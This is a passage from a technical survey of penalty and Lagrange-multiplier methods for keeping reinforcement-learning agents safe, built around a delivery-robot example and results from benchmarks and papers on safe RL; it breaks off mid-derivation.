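These results suggest that a designer can choose λ by starting with a value so large that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent first does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discuss this procedure for a powerful AI whose impact they measure against a world in which nobody turned it on. Turner and colleagues are more hopeful about the procedure and recommend it because any error would make the agent too cautious, though they say only that it "seemingly" works.

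If doing nothing has a return and a cost of zero, it is the best policy as long as R ≤ λC for every other policy. As λ falls, the first policy to overtake it is the one with the highest ratio of return to cost. In the yard where the detour has a cost of 0.1, this ratio is 80 for the detour, 14 for the edge, 7.5 for the clipped corner and 5 for the straight route. The robot starts taking the detour when λ falls below 80 and changes to the edge only when λ falls below about 6.7, so a designer who is lowering λ has plenty of room to stop before the robot takes the edge.

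Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the safe range is always so wide. They imagine a designer who lowers the weight for a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skips past the safe range to dangerous behaviour on the next step. Smaller steps would help if a safe range exists, but sometimes none does. Suppose the robot can only park, drive straight, or take a moderate route with a return of 8 and a cost of 2. The ratio of return to cost is 5 for the straight route and 4 for the moderate one. The robot parks until λ falls to 5 and then switches to driving straight, its most hazardous option, without taking the moderate route at any λ.

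A plan with a high ratio can also do a lot of harm. A plan with a return of 1,000 and a cost of 10 has a ratio of 100, so the robot would adopt it before the detour. Armstrong and Levinstein's framework partly guards against this by giving the AI a goal function with an upper bound that the AI can come close to without much difficulty. If returns can't exceed 20, a plan with a cost of 10 has a ratio of at most 2.

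Their main objection is that low impact may be incompatible with any useful action. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI acted, which could influence later research and economic policy. If the AI can predict these effects, every visible action has a large impact, and the AI can keep its impact low only by doing nothing.

They therefore look for ways to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. The designer could leave the content of the AI's message out of the impact calculation, though the message could then be dangerous. In another scheme, two AIs each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each assumes the other is switched off and the laser will miss, so it can give the right coordinate and still expect to have little impact. Because both are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it.

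Some evidence suggests that an impact penalty can leave an agent useful in larger simulated worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four tasks in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. This is evidence against the claim that such penalties always lead to inactivity. It does not test Armstrong and Levinstein's objection, which concerns an AI whose actions people notice and respond to, because SafeLife contains no such people. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) also describes the early results as promising for some kinds of side effect, but warns that important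 challenges remain.

### When no policy meets the budget

A designer may set a budget that no policy can meet. Suppose pedestrians near the robot add a cost of 0.5 to all six original options, including parking, and the budget is 0.2. Adding the same cost to every option doesn't change the order of their scores, so the robot still takes the detour at any λ above 6. The detour's cost is 0.5, the lowest attainable, and raising λ to a million doesn't lower it.

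For λ above 6, the highest value of the Lagrangian is 8 − λ(0.5 − 0.2) = 8 − 0.3λ. This falls without limit as λ grows, so no optimal multiplier exists here. A rule that raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the budget would keep raising it forever.

Beutler and Ross treat the case of an infinite multiplier separately. They point out that some deterministic policy attains the lowest cost of any policy. A designer can therefore check whether a budget can be met by ignoring reward and solving for the lowest cost. If that cost exceeds the budget, she has to relax the budget or give the agent safer options.

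When the budget exactly equals the lowest attainable cost, there may also be no finite λ at which the agent meets it. The original yard doesn't have this problem, because the detour meets a budget of zero at any λ above 6. But suppose an agent chooses how much care e to take, from 0 to 1, with a return of −e and a cost of (1 − e)². For λ of at least 1/2, its best choice is e = 1 − 1/(2λ), which leaves a cost of 1/(4λ²). That is 0.0025 at λ = 10 and positive at every finite λ, so the agent never meets a budget of zero. The best return within a budget d is −1 + √d. Its slope, the shadow price, is 1/(2√d), which grows without limit as d approaches zero, so no finite λ is large enough.

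Beutler and Ross mention that such cases exist and that the Lagrangian method can't handle them. In their general setting, they leave open how to find a policy that meets such a budget and how to get the best return within it. With a single choice of e, the answer to both is obvious, since only full care meets the budget.

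## When a finite penalty is enough to exclude the hazard

A sufficient penalty is a finite λ above which every optimal policy minimises cost. Every problem with finitely many deterministic policies has one, as the last section showed, and for the delivery robot any λ above 6 is enough.

Any λ above M/Δ is guaranteed to be large enough. Here M is the highest return of any deterministic policy minus the lowest, and Δ is the gap between the minimum cost, $C_{\min}$, and the next-lowest cost of any deterministic policy.

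To prove this, compare a cost minimiser σ with a deterministic policy π that has a higher cost. The lead of σ over π is

$$\lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - C_{\min}\big) - \big(R(\pi) - R(\sigma)\big) \;\ge\; \lambda\Delta - M$$

which is positive when λ exceeds M/Δ. No such π can then be optimal, and neither can a mixture that includes one.

For the robot, M is 20 − 0 = 20 and Δ is 1, the cost of the edge route, so the bound is 20. The true threshold is 6. The bound is loose partly because it guarantees more than the designer needs. Above M/Δ even the worst cost minimiser beats every hazardous route, and parking only overtakes the edge at λ = 14. She needs only the best cost minimiser to win, and for that the exact threshold is

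$$\lambda_{\text{suff}} = \max_{\pi:\,C(\pi) > C_{\min}} \frac{R(\pi) - R_\infty}{C(\pi) - C_{\min}}$$

where $R_\infty$ is again the highest return among the cost minimisers. The ratios are 6 for the edge, 3.5 for the clipped corner, 3 for the straight route and 1.33 for the reckless one. M/Δ also combines the return of the straight route with the cost of the edge, though no route has both.

The designer can use the exact formula only if they already know the best safe route. To use M/Δ, they need only an upper limit on M and a lower limit on Δ, and if they know nothing else, no smaller penalty is guaranteed to exclude the hazard. For example, a robot that could only park or take a route with a return of 20 and a cost of 1 would need a λ of 20. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves a matching result for a single decision. When every action's value lies between −B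 and B, a fixed penalty guarantees a permitted choice if and only if it exceeds 2B. No fixed penalty guarantees this if the values are unbounded.

M is usually easy to bound. For example, if an agent earns between 0 and 1 per step for n steps, its returns span at most n. Δ is also easy to bound when the cost counts whole events and there is no randomness or discounting. Costs are then whole numbers, so Δ is at least 1, and a penalty larger than M per event is enough. With randomness or discounting, Δ may be less than 1.

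### Safe value functions

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a failure 100 steps ahead is weighted by 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 10, so M/Δ could reach about 376,000. Massiani and colleagues get a much smaller threshold in *Safe Value Functions* by comparing values at the moment the agent gives up its last chance of safety, so the steps before that moment don't affect the threshold.

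The setup includes a failure set, the states that the agent must never enter. From some states outside this set, failure is already unavoidable. A robot that has driven off a shelf isn't broken until it lands, but nothing it does in the air will help. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. An agent inside the kernel can always stay inside, but once it leaves, it fails within some maximum number of steps, $T_f$. The dynamics are deterministic, and the agent receives a penalty $p$ once, when it fails. This penalty is the Lagrange multiplier for a cost equal to the discounted value of one failure.

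Now consider an agent inside the kernel. An action that keeps it there is worth at least $r_{\text{in}} + \gamma v_{\text{in}}$, where $r_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for such an action and $v_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest value of the best safe policy anywhere in the kernel. An action that leaves is worth at most $r_{\text{out}} + \gamma v_{\text{out}}(p)$, built in the same way from the highest reward for an unsafe action and the highest penalised value outside. Leaving is never optimal if

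$$r_{\text{out}} + \gamma\, v_{\text{out}}(p) \;<\; r_{\text{in}} + \gamma\, v_{\text{in}}$$

Raising p lowers $v_{\text{out}}$ as far as the designer likes. Outside the kernel, the agent collects at most some reward $\bar r$ on each of at most $T_f + 1$ steps, and discounting reduces the penalty by a factor of $\gamma^{T_f}$ at worst:

$$v_{\text{out}}(p) \;\le\; \bar r\,\frac{1 - \gamma^{T_f+1}}{1 - \gamma} - \gamma^{T_f} p$$

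Putting this limit into the comparison and solving for p gives the threshold

$$p^* = \left[\bar r\,\frac{1 - \gamma^{T_f+1}}{1 - \gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - v_{\text{in}}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

For every penalty p above p*, all optimal policies avoid failure when the agent starts in the kernel, and they earn the highest return of any safe policy.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the lowest safe value is 0. If failure comes within 5 steps of leaving the kernel, the bracket is 4.69 + 1.11 = 5.80, and dividing by 0.9⁵ gives a threshold of about 9.8. If failure can take 20 steps, the bracket is 10.02 and the threshold is about 82. The possible gain from leaving less than doubles, so most of the increase comes from discounting. A penalty counts for 59% of its size at 5 steps and 12% at 20.

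In general p* is only an upper limit on the penalty needed, but for Massiani and colleagues' robot on a shelf it is exact. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end of the shelf, which takes 5 seconds from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge instead, it gains 1 unit per second while it falls for 1 second, and then it breaks. Without discounting, the penalty would have to exceed 5 + 1 = 6. Their continuous-time formula multiplies a reward t seconds away by $e^{-t/\tau}$, so a smaller τ gives later rewards less weight. The threshold is 4.4 at τ = 1 but 27 at τ = 0.25, because a penalty one second away is then discounted almost to nothing. The threshold also rises to 5.4 at τ = 10, because the loss from driving to the far end is discounted much less.

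They conclude that if one hopeless state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. Penalising the shelf robot at the ledge instead of on the ground would lower the threshold at τ = 1 from 4.4 to 1.6.

### How the reward changes the penalty needed

The threshold depends on rewards in places where the designer may not have thought about safety. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that uses a thruster to control its distance from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They computed the optimal values on a grid for three different rewards, with a discount factor of 0.6.

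| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit at rest, 0 elsewhere | Any positive number |
| 1 whenever the satellite is near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, minus a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

With the simplest reward, the satellite can reach its target from every state in the kernel, and it earns nothing by failing. Adding a reward for being near the target distance also rewards a satellite that is passing through too fast to save itself. Adding a penalty on speed makes some safe states worth less than states where failure is unavoidable, because a satellite may have to move fast and burn fuel to survive. An engineer might make either change to help the agent learn.

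At a discount factor of 0.6, a failure eight steps away counts for less than 2% of its penalty. This is why the penalty is as large as 111, even though the reward never exceeds 1 per step and can't total more than 2.5 after discounting. Massiani and colleagues say the safe way to reshape a reward is to add positive rewards inside the kernel or negative ones outside it, since neither raises the threshold. This is difficult because the designer seldom knows exactly where the kernel ends.

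### A penalty at every step after failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, start from almost the same idea. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does, like a car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. They assume that the violation follows within H steps. The agent then stays in the unsafe state for ever and pays a charge c at every step. Their lemma says that safe actions always have higher values than unsafe ones if

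$$c > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With the same rewards and discount factor as before, c must exceed 0.69 for H = 5 and 7.2 for H = 20. These thresholds are much lower than 9.8 and 82 mainly because the agent receives the penalty at every step from the failure onward. Discounted to the moment of failure, these penalties add up to c/(1 − γ), which is ten times c here.

| | Failure within 5 steps | Failure within 20 steps |
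|---|---|---|
| Massiani and colleagues, paid once | 9.8 | 82.4 |
| Thomas and colleagues, paid at each step | 0.69 | 7.2 |
| The same charge as a lump sum | 6.9 | 72.3 |
| Lump sum with one more step before failure | 8.8 | 81.4 |

The last row corrects a small slip. In the assumption, the H steps start at the irrecoverable state, but in the proof they start one state earlier, where the agent chooses the unsafe action. With H = 5 and c = 0.8, which is above the stated threshold, an unsafe action that earns 1 on each of six steps before the violation is worth 4.686 − 4.252 = 0.434, so it beats staying safe and earning nothing. Counting the extra step raises the required c to 0.88. The remaining difference of exactly 1 between the two lump sums arises because Massiani and colleagues' bound also allows a reward in the failing step.

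Thomas and colleagues use their formula to set the penalty automatically. The algorithm tracks the highest and lowest rewards so far and recomputes c. Their experiments use a horizon of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. They also extend the lemma to an agent that has only a model of its surroundings. If the true next state is always among those the model predicts, the agent can judge each action by its worst predicted outcome. Its chosen action is then safe wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Far from familiar situations, the model has to include so many possible outcomes that there may be no action that meets this threshold.

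### When chance plays a part

Random outcomes shrink Δ, because two policies may differ only slightly in how often they fail. *ROSARL* gives a penalty for tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. An agent that reaches an unsafe state must receive a reward below

$$-\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

and also below $R_{\min}$, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step. D is the longest time that any policy takes on average to finish. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and it is the smallest such difference between any two policies. The formula has the same shape as M/Δ, with the reward range times D in place of M and κ in place of Δ. In a four-state example where p measures the randomness of the moves, κ is 1 − 2p for p below one half. At p = 0.49 the factor 1/κ is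 50, and at p = 0.5 no finite penalty comes out of the formula.

*ROSARL* defines κ in a way that makes it more fragile than Δ. If two different policies fail equally often from every state, κ is zero and the formula doesn't apply. Such ties don't invalidate the M/Δ bound, because Δ only measures the gap above the lowest cost.

In a random environment, a sufficient penalty makes the agent minimise the probability of failure, but that probability may still be large. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in much of a random environment even the best policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state. They therefore use the probability of a violation instead of classifying each state as safe or unsafe.

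If failure is certain in the long run, the penalty may have no effect. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step when it works carefully and 3 when it works fast, with a breakdown risk of 1% and 2% per step respectively. Without discounting, it earns an average of 100 before breaking down if it works carefully and 150 if it works fast. It eventually breaks down either way, so the cost is 1 in both cases and the machine works fast at every λ. With a discount factor of 0.99, later breakdowns count for less, and a penalty above about 299 makes the machine work carefully. A designer who wants a longer working life has to build that preference into the cost signal or the discounting. Massiani and colleagues restrict their proof to deterministic systems. They expect it to extend to random systems where safety can still be guaranteed from some states, but they expect penalising failure to harm optimality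 where it can't be guaranteed from any.

### When no finite penalty is enough

In the last section, an agent that chose how much care to take kept some cost at every finite λ. To see why, suppose the agent chooses its cost x directly, between 0 and 1, and receives a return of √x. It maximises √x − λx, so for λ of at least 1/2 it chooses x = 1/(4λ²), which is never zero. The switching ratio between x and zero is √x/x = 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks, so at any finite λ the agent does better with a small enough positive cost than with none.

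M/Δ can't be used here because costs come arbitrarily close to the minimum, so Δ is zero. A finite threshold can still exist when the range of options is continuous. If the return were 2x instead of √x, for example, any λ above 2 would give x = 0. If the ratio in the exact formula has a finite upper limit over all policies, every λ above that limit is sufficient. Otherwise, at any λ some hazardous policy outscores the best cost minimiser.

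If x is restricted to multiples of a fixed step, there is again a finite threshold, but it depends on the size of the step. The threshold is exactly 1/√0.01 = 10 for multiples of 0.01 and 100 for multiples of 0.0001. A penalty that excludes the hazard in a simulation with coarse steps could therefore fail on the real machine, which may allow smaller values of x.

Beutler and Ross mention that the multiplier can be infinite but give no example. The square root is one, and it fits their setting because they allow a continuous range of actions and the agent needs only a single state. They also prove that the multiplier is finite if some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. In the square root example, a designer who allows a cost of 0.0025 needs only λ = 10.

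The shape of the cost signal matters as much as its weight. If the agent incurred a flat cost of 1 for any x above zero, its best hazardous option would score 1 − λ, and it would choose zero at any λ above 1. A penalty that rises from zero at the edge of the permitted range is weaker. With a return of x and a cost of x², the agent chooses 1/(2λ) at large λ and never reaches zero, because a very small excess adds almost no penalty. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite weight to reproduce a constraint exactly, and that only certain penalties with a sharp corner can do so at a finite weight. Even a corner isn't always enough, since *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) uses a penalty that grows in proportion to the distance outside a permitted region, up to a cap, and warns that the system may still cross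 the boundary at any finite weight.

### Agents that keep some randomness

Many training methods add a bonus for randomness, often the policy's entropy multiplied by a factor α, called the temperature. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier analysis to this case and shows that no finite penalty fully excludes the hazard, because the optimal policy gives every action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by α, which is never zero.

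Two weaker results have been proved for finite penalties. For any tolerance δ above zero, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below δ. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every state is safe, so an agent that always takes its most likely action avoids failure.

In the example of the robot with six routes, a higher temperature α means that a larger penalty λ is needed to keep hazardous trips rare. At λ = 10 and α = 1, the robot takes a hazardous route on 1.8% of trips. Raising α to 4 with the same λ increases this to 26%, and λ has to rise to about 22 to bring it below 2% again. The detour is the most likely route in all three cases.

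In a longer task, a higher temperature also has a benefit. An agent near a cliff has fewer safe actions, so an agent that values variety keeps its distance. Massiani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum with a penalty of 90 for falling, then added random disturbances and had each agent take its most likely action. At a disturbance size of 1.0, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those trained at a temperature of 1.0 avoided it in all of them. But valuing variety can also stop an agent from doing its task, and at high temperatures some of their hopping robots learned to stand still.

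### Budgets above zero

A plain penalty can't guarantee a budget above zero, because safe and unsafe policies may tie at the right multiplier. The designer can avoid this by charging only the excess over the budget:

$$R(\pi) - k \max\{0,\; C(\pi) - d\}$$

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this objective has exactly the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever k exceeds the optimal multiplier λ*. The proof requires a concave return, a convex cost and some option strictly within the budget. Averages over occupation measures meet the first two conditions.

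For the robot with a budget of 2, λ* is 2, so k = 3 is enough. The best mixture, which drives straight on one trip in three, scores 16. Driving straight every time scores 20 − 3 × 2 = 14, and taking the edge every time also scores 14.

This only works if the designer penalises the excess in the average cost. An ordinary reward signal penalises each trip separately, so a straight trip scores 14, the edge 14 and the clipped corner 15, and the robot always takes the clipped corner. That choice suits a limit that applies to every trip, but it earns 1 less than the mixture.

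Neither version helps if the budget is below the lowest attainable cost. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason under a limit on worst-case cost, suggests recording the costs of correct answers from a model trained only by imitation, then setting the budget near the top of that range. This ensures that at least some known behaviour meets the budget.

### Neural networks

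Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when the agent is a neural network. Their proof treats values inside and outside the viability kernel as independent, so a larger penalty can lower the outside values without changing the inside ones. A network computes all its values from the same parameters. Lowering its estimate for a state where failure is unavoidable may also lower its estimate for a similar safe state, and the agent may then avoid the safe state.

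The M/Δ argument still holds for any finite list of networks, but it guarantees only the lowest cost on that list. If no network of the chosen size can distinguish a safe gap from a dangerous one, that cost may be well above zero. Many networks also choose actions using the exponential formula above, even without an entropy bonus. Training can push such a network's probability of taking the edge route towards zero, but no setting of its parameters makes it exactly zero. The threshold is still useful for the robot, because above λ = 6 every reduction in that probability improves the score.

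A penalty large enough to rule out failure still gives the agent no reason to stay further from failure than necessary. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested whether a heavier collision penalty would make an agent pass pillars at a greater distance when it couldn't fully observe its surroundings. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each value, had only a partial and unreliable effect on this safety margin. A reward that depended on the distance to the pillars produced a margin in every run. The paper doesn't rule out that an even larger penalty would have worked, but a designer who wants the agent to keep its distance can include distance in the reward.

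## What trained agents did at different multipliers

The results so far describe agents that find the best policy for their weight, λ. To test how ordinary training responds to λ, Spoor and colleagues trained many agents that differed only in this weight, using eight tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot that can turn and drive has to circle, reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding certain areas and objects. In four velocity tasks, simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) have to run forward as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit.

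For each task, they fixed λ at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each value they trained ten agents with PPO for 35 million steps, each with a different random seed, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. The sweep took 2,000 training runs.

Cost fell as λ rose in all eight tasks. Return also fell, except for slight rises over small ranges of λ on Push and Hopper. Spoor and colleagues attribute these rises to the smoothing of noisy results. Neighbouring values of λ in the sweep differ by only about 21%, so the error bound for imperfect optimisers allows return to rise by up to about five times the agents' combined shortfall. Individual runs were also less regular than the smoothed curves and varied widely between seeds.

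### Why this λ is not quite the multiplier

Spoor and colleagues multiplied the cost term by a factor β, taken from Stooke and colleagues, so each unit of cost had weight λβ rather than λ. A larger λ could come with a smaller β, and the monotonicity proof doesn't cover that case.

The rescaling also changes what a fixed λ does. Let $g_R$ and $g_C$ be the gradients of return and cost, the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises each of them fastest. With u = λ/(1 + λ), each training step moves the parameters along

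$$(1-u)\,g_R - u\,\beta\, g_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_C\|}$$

For a small step, the change in cost is proportional to the product of this direction with $g_C$:

$$(1-u)\,g_R\cdot g_C - u\,\|g_R\|\,\|g_C\| \;\le\; (1-2u)\,\|g_R\|\,\|g_C\|$$

The right-hand side is negative when u is above 1/2, that is, when λ is above 1. With exact gradients and small steps, any λ above 1 would therefore keep lowering the cost until one of the gradients vanished. By the same argument, any λ below 1 would keep raising the return, and only λ = 1 would let the agent settle on a compromise. The trained agents responded much more gradually than this, presumably because β was a running average and both gradients were noisy estimates.

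Spoor and colleagues estimated λ* for two cost limits in each task by finding where the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit.

| Task | λ* at the lower limit | λ* at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (limits 10 and 25) | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Goal (10 and 25) | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Button (10 and 25) | 7.95 | 4.33 |
| Push (10 and 25) | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Hopper (25 and 400) | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d (25 and 400) | 1.19 | 0.53 |
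| HalfCheetah (25 and 400) | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant (25 and 400) | 1.28 | 0.61 |

In every task, the lower limit required a higher multiplier, as expected if λ* is a shadow price. The 0.07 for Hopper is less reliable than the other values because it lies below the smallest weight in the sweep. The four velocity tasks required similar multipliers at a limit of 25, but λ* at that limit ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across all eight tasks, so rescaling didn't produce a single weight that suits every task.

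They also plotted return against cost. On Circle, cutting the cost below about 20 loses a lot of return, while allowing more than 20 gains little. On Button, return rises with cost at a roughly constant rate. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The flatter stretch lies below a straight line joining the parts of the curve on either side, like the clipped corner in the robot's yard, which is not the best option at any multiplier. Either the agents in that stretch were not optimal, or noise distorted the curve.

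### Caution or failure to learn

An agent that earns a low return at a large multiplier may have become cautious, as the theory predicts, or may never have learned the task. Spoor and colleagues' results for agents trained at the estimated λ* include both cases.

On Button with a limit of 10, agents trained at λ = 7.95 had a return of 0.28 and a cost of 11.39. Agents trained at 4.33, the estimate for the looser limit, had a return of 3.79 and a cost of 14.11, so nearly doubling the multiplier removed a fifth of the cost and almost all of the return. Agents whose multiplier changed during training had a return of 0.47 and a cost of 7.78. Compared with the agents trained at 7.95, their return was within the noise, but their cost was lower by more than the noise. Since a policy with about the same return and a third less cost was available, the policy learned at a fixed 7.95 was not the best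 choice for any positive multiplier.

On Ant with a limit of 25, the agents trained at λ = 1.28 had an average cost of 0.52 and an average return of −2,602. The penalty can't explain a return this low, even though the low cost suggests extreme caution. However large λ is, an optimal agent's return never falls below that of the best cost minimiser, and a robot that stands still can't break a speed limit and gives up only the reward for moving. The large negative return suggests that the robots were thrashing rather than standing still, because simulators of this kind penalise effort in the joints.

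The fixed weight gave up a lot of reward for a small reduction in cost. One group of Ant agents, whose multiplier changed during training, earned a reward of 3,332 at a cost of 18.60. The fixed-weight result is better only if avoiding one unit of cost is worth more than 328 units of reward. The agents trained for a limit of 400 earned only about 1.4 more reward for each extra unit of cost. The standard deviation of the fixed-weight return was 6,697, more than twice the size of the average, so a few very bad runs may account for most of the lost reward.

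The agents' behaviour on the other velocity tasks looks more like real caution. With a cost limit of 25, the fixed-weight HalfCheetah agents had a cost of only 4.82 and still earned a reward of 2,862. Agents with an adjusted multiplier had a cost of 22.26 and earned slightly less reward, 2,746.

With a cost limit of 400, the HalfCheetah agents trained at a fixed λ had an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428. Because cost can't be negative, a spread that large means that at least one of the ten runs had a cost above 850. A possible theoretical explanation for the spread is that very different policies can score equally well at λ*, so small random differences in training decide which one an agent learns.

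A heavy penalty can also prevent learning. At first, an agent acts almost at random, so it often runs into hazards and rarely reaches its goal. If λ is large, it mostly learns that moving leads to penalties. If it then stops moving, it never discovers that some ways of moving are safe and earn rewards. This can happen even when the best policy at that λ is an active one, like the delivery robot's detour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that excessive punishment may make an agent too conservative to explore.

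### A multiplier that adjusts itself

After each round of training, the standard rule for an adjusted multiplier sets

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\}$$

where C is the measured cost and the step size η controls how fast λ changes. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for hazards.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 2, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.5. In each round the robot takes the best route for the current λ, and if routes tie it takes the least hazardous one.

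| Round | λ | Route | C | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Straight | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | Straight | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | Edge | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Straight | 4 | +1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | Edge | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | Edge | 1 | −0.5 |

Round 6 starts from the same λ as round 3, so rounds 3 to 5 repeat forever. The robot drives straight once in every three rounds. Its average cost is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, exactly the budget, although neither route has a cost of 2. Its average return is (20 + 14 + 14)/3 = 16, which matches the best mixture. If the robot took the more hazardous route in a tie, it would start with the reckless route and λ would overshoot to 3.5, but the robot would still end up driving straight a third of the time.

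The average has to meet the budget because λ keeps a running total of the excess. Each update raises λ by at least η(C − d), so adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} C_k - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta\, T}$$

If λ stays bounded, the upper bound on how far the average cost can exceed the budget shrinks to zero as training goes on. In the trace, λ never exceeds 2.5, so the average cost over 100 rounds is at most 0.05 above the budget.

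A smaller step size makes λ swing less but doesn't stop the robot from alternating. At η = 0.05, λ takes 20 rounds to reach 2 and then moves between 1.95 and 2.05, and the robot still drives straight in a third of the rounds. The inequality applies to the average over all of training, not to the final policy. If training stops after round 4, the resulting robot always drives straight and uses twice the budget.

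### Why a budget of zero is hard to train with

If the budget is zero, the rule becomes λ ← λ + ηC. Cost can't be negative, so λ never falls. It always equals its starting value plus η times the total cost the agent has incurred in training, including from accidents in the early, unskilled rounds.

This does no damage in the robot's yard. One straight trip raises λ to 2, eight trips along the edge raise it to 6, and the robot then takes the detour, which has no cost, so λ stops rising. But if the detour crosses a cycle path and has a cost of 0.1, every detour adds 0.05 to λ. After about 1,460 detours λ reaches 80, and the robot stays parked from then on. A smaller cost would only delay this. An agent that explores faces the same problem even if a perfectly safe policy exists, because its occasional random actions incur some cost, which permanently raises λ.

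In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested two Lagrangian methods with a budget of zero on six box-pushing tasks from Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues had allowed a cost of 25. The PPO-Lagrangian agents completed the task in at most 3% of episodes, and the TRPO-Lagrangian agents, whose method builds on another standard algorithm, in at most 11%. Most of the agents still incurred some cost. In one of the harder tasks, the PPO-Lagrangian agents succeeded in only 1% of episodes and incurred an average cost of 54.

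Caution can't explain all of these results. When Yang and colleagues measured reward instead of success, over full-length episodes, the PPO-Lagrangian agents scored below zero in four of the six tasks, with a low of −7.62. The reward is mainly for progress towards the goal, so a robot that never moved would have scored higher. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to unstable training.

Their own method succeeded in 55% to 88% of episodes in the same six tasks, with an average cost of less than 0.5. This shows that behaviour could be both useful and nearly harmless in these tasks. The learned policy only chooses the next point for the robot to aim at, and a separate planner finds a path there that avoids the obstacles. The comparison with other ways of learning is uneven, though, because the planner receives noisy measurements of each obstacle's position and information about which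 objects the robot may touch.

The two approaches were also compared on a real robot arm that had to push a box around obstacles. Their safety records were equal, as neither incurred any cost in ten trials. However, the planner-based robot delivered the box eight times, while the TRPO-Lagrangian robot moved towards the box but never delivered it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, with agents often either failing to improve or still exceeding the cost limit when it is close to zero. A single unsafe action is enough to break the limit in an episode that may last thousands of steps, and it is hard to tell from the total cost which action caused the breach. One remedy is to give each situation its own limit and multiplier, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the multiplier may then tend to infinity in critically dangerous situations, which causes numerical problems.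 Their method instead uses a fixed weight of 5 on any cost above the limit, then corrects the chosen action directly.

Tightening a limit can even raise the trained agent's cost. In *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), agents learned the Hopper task at limits of 25, 15 and 5 with SAC and TD3, two algorithms that reuse stored experience. Their multipliers followed either the standard rule or the PID rule described below.

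| Method | Cost at limit 25 | Cost at limit 15 | Cost at limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, standard rule | 17.1 | 22.6 | 32.7 |
| SAC, PID rule | 34.1 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| TD3, standard rule | 72.9 | 7.3 | 390.2 |
| TD3, PID rule | 32.4 | 28.1 | 79.4 |

All four methods had a higher cost at a limit of 5 than at a limit of 25. The individual figures are rough, because there were only five seeds and results varied widely between episodes, but a cost of 390 is far above any of these limits. On a navigation task, the same methods behaved as intended. The cost of SAC with the standard rule fell from 21.3 to 11.7 to 5.1 as the limit tightened, though its return also dropped slightly. A strict limit therefore doesn't cause failure on its own, but a designer can't assume that tightening the limit will reduce harm.

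### Where the oscillation comes from

In the trace, the robot switches to its best route as soon as λ changes. A neural network changes gradually, so its cost responds to λ with a delay, which can make the cycle much larger.

The robot's problem is simple enough to show this exactly. Let the robot drive straight with probability p and take the edge otherwise, so that its return is 14 + 6p and its cost is 1 + 3p. With a budget of 2, suppose training moves p in the direction that raises the penalised objective, while λ follows the excess cost at speed α:

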